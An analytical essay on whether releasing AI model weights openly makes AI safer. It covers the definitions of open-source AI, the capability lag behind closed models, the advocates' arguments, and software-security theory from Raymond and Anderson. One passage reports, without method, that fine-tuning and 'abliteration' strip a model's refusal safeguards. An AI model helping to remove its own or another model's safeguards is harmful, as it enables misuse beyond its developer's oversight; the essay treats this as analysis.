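# Open-weight release as a safety strategy: public scrutiny, shared defence and the problem of recall

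## What is released when a model is opened

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are enough to run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through an app or an online service. Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, and Claude, from the American company Anthropic, is closed. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in a 2024 letter that publishing models makes AI safer, and companies and researchers have disputed the claim ever since. Much of the dispute depends on what a developer releases when it opens a model and what it keeps.

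### Weights, and what it takes to use them

A language model produces text by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the tokens before it. The model's architecture fixes the sequence of calculations, and the weights are the quantities that those calculations multiply and add. They start out as random numbers. During training, the developer's software compares the model's prediction with the token that really comes next, and works out for each weight which way a small change would reduce the error. Then it makes that change. In its simplest form the rule is

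new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w),

where L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. After a great many such steps the weights hold everything the model has learned.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model receives these numbers as a set of files. To run it, they also need inference code, which carries out the calculations, and enough computer memory to hold the weights. Memory is the main obstacle for the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model at the end of 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. They take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each, as is common, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so even the compressed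 weights would fill the memory of ten H200s. The model uses only about 104 billion of its weights for any one token, which saves computation but little memory, because the next token may need different weights. IT之家 points out that hardly anyone can run such a model on a home graphics card, even though anyone can download it.

Renting the hardware is easier. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used H200 and newer B200 chips in the cloud to test the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Many useful models are also far smaller. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe turns recorded calls into text on a single graphics chip, so a bank can keep recordings of its customers on its own premises, as PYMNTS reported in *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Small models also improve quickly. An August 2025 study by the research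 group Epoch AI, listed on its page *Open-weight models*, found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year or less. A leading model's size therefore limits who can run it at release much more than it limits who can run an equally capable model a year later.

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from existing weights. It uses the procedure described above, usually with far fewer examples, chosen to teach the model a task or a way of answering. For instance, the expense company Ramp and the accounting firm EY are tuning Nvidia's open models to handle financial documents, according to PYMNTS in *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Adjusting every weight takes several times as much memory as running the model, because the software has to store extra numbers for each weight. A common shortcut is to leave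 the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, which takes much less memory.

Developers do the same thing on a larger scale. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training its predecessor, Kimi K3, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. An outsider with the weights and enough hardware can do this too, without telling the developer.

### Three things called "open source AI"

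Writers on AI use "open source" loosely to mean software source code, published weights, or published weights together with the data and code used to produce them.

The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, is open source in the original sense. Human programmers wrote its source code, which anyone can read, change and rebuild into the file that a computer runs. Nobody writes a model's weights line by line, however, and even the model's developer finds it hard to repeat the training process and get the same result. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, draws this contrast in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, using Linux as its example.

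Meta published the weights of Llama 2 but not the material that produced them. Users can run and fine-tune the model, but they cannot look up its training data or retrace how Meta trained it. Open-weight models are usually released this way. Researchers at the security firm F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, found that the makers of Chinese open-weight models mostly do not disclose their training data.

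The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo's weights, training data and code. An outsider can trace a behaviour back to the text that may have caused it, or remove some of the data and train a new version.

The Open Source Initiative settled on a formal standard in late 2024; InfoQ (2024) reported its release that November. Under version 1.0 of the Initiative's definition, a system counts as open source AI only if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms real, the developer has to provide three things:

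- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings;
- the complete code for preparing the data, for training and for running the system;
- information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The last item does not require developers to release all their data. They must share any data they are free to pass on, and list public or purchasable data with directions for getting it. If privacy law or another rule prevents sharing, as with medical records, a detailed description is enough. The Open Source Initiative defends this exception, arguing that open source AI would shrink to a tiny niche without it. Some in the open-source community disagree because they think anything less than full access to the data compromises transparency and security.

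When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, OLMo and Pythia, a model from the research group EleutherAI, passed. Meta's Llama 2 and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, did not. The Initiative says these results are not certifications. The Decoder likewise reported at the time that Llama and many other current models fell short of the requirements.

A licence can also disqualify a model from being open source. Anyone may use, modify and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a company that sells access to it and bills more than 20 million dollars a year must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. That conflicts with the freedom to use a system without asking permission. CBS News's *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Kimi as both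 open-weight and open source, using "open source" more loosely than the Initiative does. The Initiative's definition contains no safety requirements, and the Initiative treats responsible development as a separate matter.

### Which safeguards travel with a download

Developers protect their models against misuse with built-in and external safeguards. Built-in safeguards, such as a tendency to refuse requests for help with a weapon, are trained into the weights. External safeguards are placed around the model and work only where somebody operates them. They include filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of use, limits on the number of requests, and bans on abusive accounts.

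The developer of a closed model can see how people use it and can close their accounts, because every request passes through the developer's computers. CBS News gives an example from 2026, when Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. When a person runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the developer cannot see how they use it and has no account to close.

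Only the safeguards built into the model come with its files. Whoever runs the model has to supply the rest. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper, summarised by Help Net Security, that many organisations will be responsible for controls they were used to getting from a provider. They recommend that these organisations add their own input filters, output moderation, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight. A developer can publish a filter as a separate download, but it cannot make anyone use it.

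Recipients can also change the model's built-in safeguards. Fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its safeguards without harming its performance on ordinary tasks, according to the same joint paper, even if the person doing it does not intend this. Other people remove the safeguards on purpose. One technique, "abliteration", alters a model so that it stops refusing requests, and CBS News counted more than 8,000 models under that search term on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The count does not measure how many people use these models or what they use them for.

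Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". That is fair when the user is a determined and competent abuser, but too strong for ordinary users of an unmodified copy, which still refuses requests as its developer trained it to. It can be hard to tell whether a copy is unmodified, since a third party may have altered and reposted it. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to check a cryptographic signature, which shows whether the file they received is the one the developer published.

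### Hosting

Most people who use a large open-weight model don't download it but send requests to a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access over the internet. Access is often through an API (a connection that lets one program call another). The developer may also be a host. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API from 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. For those twelve days the model was in practice closed, and Moonshot could have filtered it, altered it or taken it offline for everyone. Large cloud companies take part in this market too. PYMNTS reported that the American developer Reflection launched its open models with more than 40 partners, including Amazon's AWS and Microsoft.

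A host has much the same control over its customers as the developer of a closed model has over its users. It can filter requests, keep records, block customers who misuse a model, or stop serving a model that turns out to be dangerous. Open-weight models can therefore have external safeguards, and hosts may provide most of the protection for the largest models, which few people can run at home. But a host's rules bind only its own customers. Someone turned away by one host can try another, or rent servers and load the files directly, and downloaded copies keep working after a host drops the model.

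Hosting also affects what researchers measure. Companies serving the same weights may compress them differently or configure them badly, which can make a model look weaker than it is. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, raises this as a possible flaw in comparisons between open and closed models.

### The capability lag

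Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion weights, in July 2024. Chinese companies became leading open-weight developers in 2025, beginning with DeepSeek's release of R1 in January. By November, CAISI described a growing number of Chinese companies as being at the global open-weight frontier. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a closed model. The newest general estimate puts the best open-weight model about three months behind the best closed models, as of 3 December 2026.

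That estimate comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measures the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December, with no stronger open-weight model released, the figure had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag at release has shown no clear trend. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

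Epoch AI found a similar figure in May 2026 using its own index. Since January, the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other methods give longer lags. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, although DeepSeek's own results had placed it level with models only two months old. CAISI included some tests that are not public, which developers cannot prepare for, and fixed its set of tests before seeing results. The LessWrong analysis also concludes that public tests understate the gap, by almost a factor of two. Poor hosting probably doesn't explain CAISI's figure, because its staff ran the model themselves and checked their set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

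The lag also varies by subject. On cybersecurity tasks it was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) regards this interval as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The lag may be lengthening. Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports an estimate of up to nine months for Chinese models, as the United States tightens its rules on renting out advanced chips and American companies make it harder to train rival models on their models' output.

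## The argument that openness makes AI safer

Zuckerberg published his letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, in July 2024, on the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Much of it is about cost, customisation and competition, but he also argues that open models will be safer than closed ones. Other advocates of open release have since made the same case in different ways.

### The 2024 letter

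Zuckerberg begins with Linux. Large technology companies once built their own closed versions of Unix, an older operating system, and Linux overtook them. Linux was popular at first because it was cheap and developers could change it, and over time it became more advanced and more secure. Zuckerberg expects AI to follow the same path. The comparison supports his claim about safety because he attributes the security of open-source software to the number of people who can inspect it.

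Zuckerberg then divides harm into two kinds. Unintentional harm happens when an AI system does damage that its operators did not intend, for example by giving bad health advice. Intentional harm happens when someone uses a model to do damage. He argues that open models should be much safer against unintentional harm because they are more transparent and can be "widely scrutinized". This is the many-eyes premise that public release makes a model safer because more people can find its flaws and get them fixed. Programmers know a version of it as Linus's law.

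Zuckerberg's category of unintentional harm includes most of the catastrophic scenarios that worry AI researchers, such as a system that copies itself or pursues a goal at humanity's expense. For his argument to hold, public scrutiny must protect people from these dangers as well as from everyday mistakes, and he gives no separate argument that it can.

For intentional harm, he asks whether a model lets someone do more harm than they could with the results of a quick Google search, since models learn from information already on the internet. This is a question of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Platformer, in *Meta unleashes its Llama*, found the reasoning sound enough for the models of 2024, which could do little more than repeat their training data, but was less sure about models that could reason and carry out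 complex plans. The question is still fair in 2026, but the answer has changed for computer attacks. A search engine can return a page about breaking into a network, whereas models from Anthropic and OpenAI have broken into other organisations' systems during tests, as Platformer noted in *Superintelligence is a dragon* (2026).

Zuckerberg accepts that individuals may one day use AI to invent new harms, but he expects larger actors to stop them. He argues that open release gives everyone similar generations of models, while governments and large institutions have more computing power than a criminal or a small group. They can therefore run the models on a larger scale to detect and block what smaller actors attempt. The shared-defence premise is that wide access to similar models lets defenders and large institutions hold attackers in check. Zuckerberg says Meta already protects its social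 networks this way, using its stronger AI systems to catch less sophisticated actors who often use smaller ones.

That comparison leaves out the important advantage Meta has in owning the networks it polices, whereas extra computing power does not let a government see what people do with downloaded models. Critics quoted by Time raised other problems. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, pointed out that some large actors are authoritarian states, and that countries with few resources are much more exposed to AI-powered attacks. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, objected that defenders have to stop every attack, because an attacker has to succeed only once.

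The argument that large actors will restrain small ones doesn't fit states with large amounts of computing power, such as China. Zuckerberg argues that closing models would not keep them from China, because China is good at espionage and most technology companies cannot protect their weights from it. He says closed models would leave the best AI with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while universities and small businesses would miss out. Miotti replied that Zuckerberg's solution to theft was to give the models away. That reply is partly fair, but Zuckerberg's point is about who else gets access, and it holds only to the extent that weights are easy to steal.

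### How other advocates vary the argument

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, had defended open models a year earlier out of concern about concentrated power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, since nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. He argues that the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the model from the public and offer a restricted service instead. But people with the full model can fine-tune it, study it and use it to build better ones, so they have far more power than the service's customers. If AI becomes extremely capable, Howard argues, a few companies will have more power than the governments meant to regulate them. He also expects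 rivals to steal the weights, or spend roughly 100 million dollars (a 2023 figure) to train their own.

Howard expects broad participation to provide safety. He argues that most people do not want to hurt others, and that with full access to the best models, experts in fields such as computer security and biological weapons could help to identify and counter threats. He would regulate risky uses of AI, but not the development of models, and would secure sensitive places such as chemical laboratories. He acknowledges that openness is "not a silver bullet". An open model trained in exactly the same way as an approved closed one could never offer the same safety guarantees, because anyone could fine-tune it for another purpose. Howard's case therefore depends on society being able to cope with unsafe models after their release.

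Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published the same year, puts more weight on scrutiny. It accepts that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but points out that proprietary technology has the same problems. It argues that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and calls openness "an antidote, not a poison". More than 1,800 people signed it, including the security expert Bruce Schneier and the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. The statement is short and does not explain how scrutiny leads to repairs. The signatories also say that they disagree about how to release open models, so signing it did not mean supporting the publication of every powerful model's weights.

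Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, gave more prominence to defence against computer attacks. Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition behind it, according to Fortune (2026), and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read it as an attempt to prevent American restrictions on open-weight models. The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to attacks. They add that outsiders can examine open models and develop safeguards for them, whereas closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see. They also argue that dependence on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

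The signatories also make the clearest concession about control, writing that after release "the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights. That may be right, but the loss of control also matters when a developer decides which models to release and how much to test them first.

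By July 2025, Zuckerberg had become more cautious, writing that Meta would need to be careful about which models it made open source because of the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, read the remark as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. His caution is hard to reconcile with a general claim that openness makes AI safer, because if that claim held at every level of ability, more dangerous models would need outside scrutiny even more.

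Zuckerberg returned to the subject on 10 August 2026 in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published by Meta. Its safety argument rests on a "balance of power". PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 23 uses of the phrase in about 6,500 words. Zuckerberg argues that people's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, and that safety has to come from many people and organisations with different AI agents that compete and check one another. For instance, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. On this view, the most dangerous thing a company can do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself.

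In 2024 Zuckerberg's argument about defence relied on everyone having similar models and large institutions having more computing power. In the 2026 essay he adds that defenders will sometimes have more advanced models, and he proposes that companies give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can strengthen critical systems early. His argument now depends on defenders having a head start as well as equal access. He also wants the balance of power to favour individuals over large institutions. These aims can conflict, because the computing power that helps a government stop a criminal also helps it control everyone else. Zuckerberg acknowledges the tension between freedom and security but does not say how large the government's advantage should be.

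Much of the essay's argument does not depend on open weights. Most of its promises concern personal agents that Meta would offer to billions of people as a service, and its only promise about open models is to "resume releasing some". Meta could give everyone a superintelligent lawyer, for example, without letting anyone download the model. The balance-of-power argument supports wide access, and publishing weights is only one way to provide it.

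### The five premises

These advocates emphasise different things, but their arguments fit together as a case with five premises:

1. Outsiders find flaws that developers miss.
2. Someone fixes the flaws they find.
3. The fixes reach the copies in use.
4. Wide access helps defenders more than attackers.
5. The alternatives to open release are less safe.

The many-eyes premise depends on the first three together. A flaw stops causing harm only after somebody has found it, somebody has repaired it and the repair has reached the people running the model. As a simple model,

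share of flaws repaired in an average copy = share found × share of those fixed × share of copies that receive the fixes.

Thorough public scrutiny can achieve very little if the fixes don't reach most copies of a model. If outsiders find 90% of a model's flaws and developers fix 90% of those, but the fixes reach only 10% of copies, then only about 8% of the flaws across all copies are repaired (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). These numbers are invented, and the calculation counts every copy equally, although a copy that serves millions of people matters more than one on a laptop.

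The argument needs the claim about defenders and attackers because some people want a model to be harmful and will refuse or undo any repair. The claim about alternatives makes the argument comparative, so advocates only have to show that open models are safer than closed ones or than whatever else regulators might require, not that they are safe.

| Premise | Zuckerberg's 2024 letter | Howard | Mozilla statement | Microsoft letter | Meta essay |
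|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders find flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly for software |
| Someone fixes them | Implied | Yes, in a quotation | Implied | Yes | Yes, for software |
| Fixes reach the copies in use | No | No | No | No; concedes loss of control | Only for software |
| Defenders gain more than attackers | Yes, through greater computing power | Yes, because most people mean well | No | In part: defenders need comparable models | Yes, through computing power and better models |
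| Alternatives are less safe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these authors claims that a repair to an open-weight model will reach the copies people have already downloaded. Zuckerberg comes closest in the Meta essay, where he writes that open-source systems have proven more secure because more people can find vulnerabilities, strengthen the systems and "easily upgrade" to the newest version. But he is describing ordinary software there, and his next sentences are about AI models that help people repair software, not about repairing the models themselves.

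The word "vulnerability" can mean a flaw in a model, such as a way to make it ignore its safeguards, or a flaw that a model helps to find in other software, and the two are easy to confuse. The signatories of the Microsoft letter write that open models allow many teams to discover and remedy vulnerabilities, without saying which kind they mean. A bank could use an open-weight model to find and fix a security flaw in its payment system, which would be a real gain for defence but would not fix a flaw in the model. Howard quotes researchers at Stanford and Princeton who argue that experts can more easily find and address the security vulnerabilities of open models. Addressing a vulnerability might mean publishing a better model, but the old one would still be in circulation.

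The comparison with software may explain why this premise is missing. People who maintain an operating system publish a corrected version, and users normally install it, so a writer who cites Linux's security record can easily assume that repairs reach users. Advocates could reply that people will move to newer models anyway because newer models are better. That is plausible for a business that wants a reliable assistant, but much less so for someone who values the old model because of its flaw.

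### From safety to prosperity

All three texts from 2024 and 2026 promise prosperity as well as safety. Zuckerberg writes in his letter that open source AI will make the world "more prosperous and safer". The Microsoft letter predicts an age of prosperity in which open weights spread the benefits of AI through factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms. The Meta essay goes further, describing a personal tutor and a tireless agent for everyone, new businesses that start without outside investors, and scientific progress fast enough to bring cures for diseases much sooner than Zuckerberg had expected.

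These futures depend on safety. The abilities that would help a scientist design a drug could also help someone design a harmful compound, as Zuckerberg acknowledges, and a society that suffered repeated attacks with such compounds would not enjoy much of the abundance he describes. Such a vision therefore has to explain how people get from today's unsolved safety problems to the good future. An assumption that does this is a bridge premise, and in these texts it is the claim that openness makes AI safer. The claim is attractive because publishing a model spreads its usefulness, and if publishing also makes the model safer, there is no need to delay the benefits while safety improves. Zuckerberg draws a similar conclusion in the essay, warning that delaying American releases by even a month could add significant risk to the country's leadership.

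Alignment usually means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend, and researchers have not solved it for highly capable systems. Zuckerberg defines it as making each agent share its user's goals. He argues that billions of people will adopt personal agents only if they trust them, and will trust them only if the agents are aligned. He concludes that if billions of people are using and scrutinising such agents, somebody must have solved alignment.

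The conclusion follows only if people would never adopt agents in large numbers before alignment is solved. But people can trust a product whose faults they have not noticed. An agent might serve its user well for years and still behave badly in a rare situation, or it might help a malicious user do harm. Mass adoption would show only that people found their agents useful and trustworthy enough to use, not that the agents were safe.

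On biological and chemical weapons, Zuckerberg argues for humility because there are few precedents. He supports work to make the models themselves less dangerous, controls on physical materials, and faster approval of treatments. If harmful cases begin to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". After a first incident, a company that runs its model as a service can change that model, but a company that has published the weights can change its next model and its advice, not the copies people have already downloaded. The missing premise about repairs matters most here, because waiting for evidence is reasonable only if people can still act on it when it comes.

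Platformer similarly argues that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power and neglects whether people can control the systems they build. It says he does not explain how his approach would handle a harm that cannot be corrected by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of Meta. Zuckerberg does discuss control in the essay, and asks companies to watch self-improving systems closely and coordinate if they see harmful behaviour. But his main remedy is for people to direct most of the world's AI computing power, which assumes that the AI agents will do what people tell them.

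### Who benefits from the argument

In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg explained why openness suited Meta. Apple's rules for the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want to depend on another company's closed technology again. If outside developers adopted Llama and built tools for it, Meta would benefit from the larger ecosystem. He also expected so much competition that publishing any one model would give away little advantage. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so releasing them for free did not undercut its revenue. He suggested that companies that did sell access had a financial motive to lobby against open models.

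That last contrast is now less sharp. In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg says he plans to let people pay for extra computing power through an auction. On the day the essay appeared, Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer and announced that it would also give developers a way to use a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

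Regulation gave Meta another reason to make the safety argument. When the 2024 letter appeared, lawmakers in California and Washington were considering bills that could have limited which models Meta published, according to Time. Many of the proposals in the 2026 essay would also help the company. Platformer lists faster construction of data centres, limits on chip exports that hold back Chinese competitors, fewer restrictions on training data, and legal protection for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). PPC Land found that the essay never mentions advertising, which earns Meta most of its money.

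Some members of the coalition behind the Microsoft letter have a commercial interest in open-weight AI. Nvidia sells chips, and thousands of companies running their own models would probably buy more of them than a handful of large providers would, as The State of AI points out. Microsoft sells closed models and hosts open ones. The letter also defends distillation, which helps companies catch up with the leaders. Google and OpenAI stand to gain less plainly, since they offer mostly closed models, but they also signed, as Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Employees of Meta and Mistral signed the earlier Mozilla statement, as did academics and campaigners with no models to sell.

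Opponents have commercial motives as well. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign the Microsoft letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a separate reply that stressed the danger of misuse. Howard points out that the white paper he criticised had many authors with connections to OpenAI and Google, which would have faced less competition under a licensing system.

Some people accept the argument for openness but distrust the companies that make it. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Chan and Ortutay that shared access to open-source AI is important for protecting systems such as voting and public benefits against attack. But he said that if everyone used systems Meta designed, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open source.

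## How public scrutiny works in open-source software

Zuckerberg attributes Linux's security to the number of people who can inspect its code, a claim programmers have debated since the 1990s. Researchers have worked out the theory behind this claim and tested it on real programs, which nobody has yet been able to do to the same extent for AI models.

### Linus's law

The programmer Eric Raymond gave the claim its best-known form in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), which contrasts two ways of writing software. In the cathedral style, a small group works in isolation and releases nothing until the software is ready. In the bazaar style, developers release early and often and accept contributions from almost anyone. Raymond had assumed that anything as large as an operating system needed the cathedral style. He changed his mind because of Linux, and then ran his own project, the email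 program fetchmail, in the bazaar style.

Eric Raymond named the principle "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" after Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. The chapter *Release Early, Release Often* also gives a longer, more cautious version. If a program has enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost every problem, and someone will find the fix obvious. The popular version drops "almost" and makes it easy to forget that Raymond was writing about people who tested and changed the program, not everyone who could have downloaded it.

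Raymond gives two reasons why having more people should help find and fix bugs. Users use a program in different ways and have different skills, so a bug that baffles one person may be easy for another. Debugging is also easy to divide among many people, because each of them has to communicate with a coordinating developer but hardly at all with the others. Torvalds corrected him by pointing out that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands and fixes it, and he thought that finding it was harder.

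For scrutiny to make software safer, six things have to happen:

1. Someone reads the code, or runs it in an unusual way. They need access, time and a reason to look.
2. They find a flaw. With security flaws, this takes the skill to think like an attacker.
3. They report it. They need to know whom to tell, and they have to prefer telling the maintainers to selling the flaw or using it.
4. A maintainer repairs it. The project needs someone with the time to understand the report and write a correction that doesn't cause new problems.
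5. The project distributes the repair. It needs a channel that users trust, often through companies that package the software.
6. Users install it. They have to hear about it, and be willing to interrupt a system that seems to work.

Raymond's argument mainly covers the steps up to the repair of a bug. He mentions that frequent releases also spread fixes quickly, which saves other people from chasing the same bug. He had little reason to worry about whether users would install fixes, because the volunteers he had in mind were keen to run the newest version.

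Raymond's examples are also mostly ordinary bugs, which people notice because they make a program crash or give wrong results. A security vulnerability may cause no trouble until an attacker uses it, so a million satisfied users may never come across it. In a 2015 study, Felivel Camilo, Andrew Meneely and Meiyappan Nagappan looked for a connection between 374,686 bugs and 703 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Bugs found before a release only weakly predicted vulnerabilities found afterwards, and the files with the most bugs for their size were not the ones with the most vulnerabilities. Raymond cites Linux's reputation for rarely crashing as evidence, but we can therefore infer little from it about how secure Linux is.

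### Anderson's equivalence argument

Attackers can also read source code to find flaws to exploit. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, concluded in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

He starts with how testing makes software more reliable. Testers find the most conspicuous bugs first, so the remaining ones are harder and harder to find. Suppose that a bug has a small chance ε of showing up in any hour of testing. The probability that it survives t hours is e^(−εt), and while it survives it adds ε to the rate at which flaws turn up. Anderson shows that in a large, well-tested program the number of bugs with a rate near ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε. In other words, there are about as many bugs that appear once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours as there are bugs that appear once in 10,000 to 100,000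 hours. Adding up what all of them contribute gives

E = ∫ (K/ε) × ε × e^(−εt) dε ≈ K/t.

In the formula, E is the chance that the next test reveals a flaw, and K is lower when the initial code is better. Doubling the total amount of testing only halves the rate at which flaws turn up, and a program that should run for 100,000 hours between failures needs about 100,000 hours of testing.

Anderson then introduces λ, the number of times harder it is to find a flaw without the source code. Put the other way round, openness makes searching λ times faster. Take K = 100, t = 1,000 hours and λ = 10. (These numbers are only for illustration; Anderson later quoted an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature systems.)

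If the program is closed, testers spend 1,000 hours on it without the source code. An attacker who also lacks the source code then finds 100/1,000 = 0.1 flaws an hour, or one every ten hours.

If the program is open, the same 1,000 hours of testing do the work of 10,000 hours without the source code. Someone still working without it would find only 100/10,000 = 0.01 flaws an hour. But the attacker can read the source code as well, and searches ten times as fast, which brings the rate back to 0.1:

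λ × K/(λt) = K/t.

Testers have removed more flaws from the open program, but attackers are better at finding those that remain, and the two effects cancel out.

The result requires testers and attackers to have the same access. If a company's own staff test with the source code and attackers work without it, the attackers' rate stays at 0.01. Anderson expects this advantage of closed software to fade, because once tens of thousands of outsiders are testing a product without its source code, their work soon outweighs that of a few dozen insiders, even if λ is as high as 100. The timing of a release also matters. If outsiders have tested a program for 1,000 hours without the source code and the company then publishes the code, attackers can at first find one flaw an hour, and the rate falls only as testers use their new access.

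The calculation also holds testing time, t, constant, whereas Linus's law concerns how openness changes it. Raymond thinks that openness attracts more testers. If openness doubled the hours in the example to 2,000, the attackers' rate would fall to 0.05. Anderson's result is therefore compatible with Linus's law, but it rules out the common assumption that making flaws easier to find is enough to make a program safer. Advocates of openness have to show that it brings more testing, better code or faster repairs.

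### Where the tie breaks

In a later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson assumes that the program has enough bugs for statistics to apply, that the bugs are independent and identically distributed, that people discover them at random, and that someone fixes each bug as soon as it is found. He did not think real software met these conditions, and hoped the theorem would draw attention to how it differs.

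Some of the departures favour open software. Programmers who know that strangers will read their code may write it more carefully, which lowers K. Users of open programs may also be more willing and able to report problems. Anderson noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and should have benefited from far more testing. He guessed that Linux made up for having less testing with better code or more effective testing, but the number of reported vulnerabilities also depends on how many skilled people are looking for them.

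Companies can have reasons to leave flaws unfixed. Anderson and his colleagues knew of makers of security products that kept quiet about a flaw until television coverage forced them to act. They once gave a company nine months to fix a flaw before they published it, and the company spent all nine months arguing about which department was to blame.

In practice, other factors favour closed software, or attackers in general. Volunteers find testing boring and mostly fix the problems that annoy them, so an obscure device driver may get much less attention from the community than from a hostile government. Bugs are also not always independent, so finding one can lead to others. Obscurity protected the processors that guard PINs in cash machines for some 20 years, while few outsiders took an interest in them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed, and the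 technology became largely ineffective.

Anderson's most worrying example applies to both open and closed programs. Suppose a system contains a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours. An attacker needs only one bug and will find it after about 1,000 hours of searching. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that these include the attacker's bug is about one in a thousand. More reviewers help, but when a system has this many rare bugs, removing them one at a time can't make it safe.

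The assumption that someone fixes a flaw immediately is especially unrealistic. According to a study Anderson cites, IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Customers also delay installing updates, often sensibly, because an update can break an important system. When Anderson wrote the later version, most network attacks used flaws that already had a patch. Publishing a flaw can therefore do harm, because it shows attackers how to break into every machine whose owner hasn't installed the patch. The problem is worse where no patch can reach the copies in use.

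### Statistical tests

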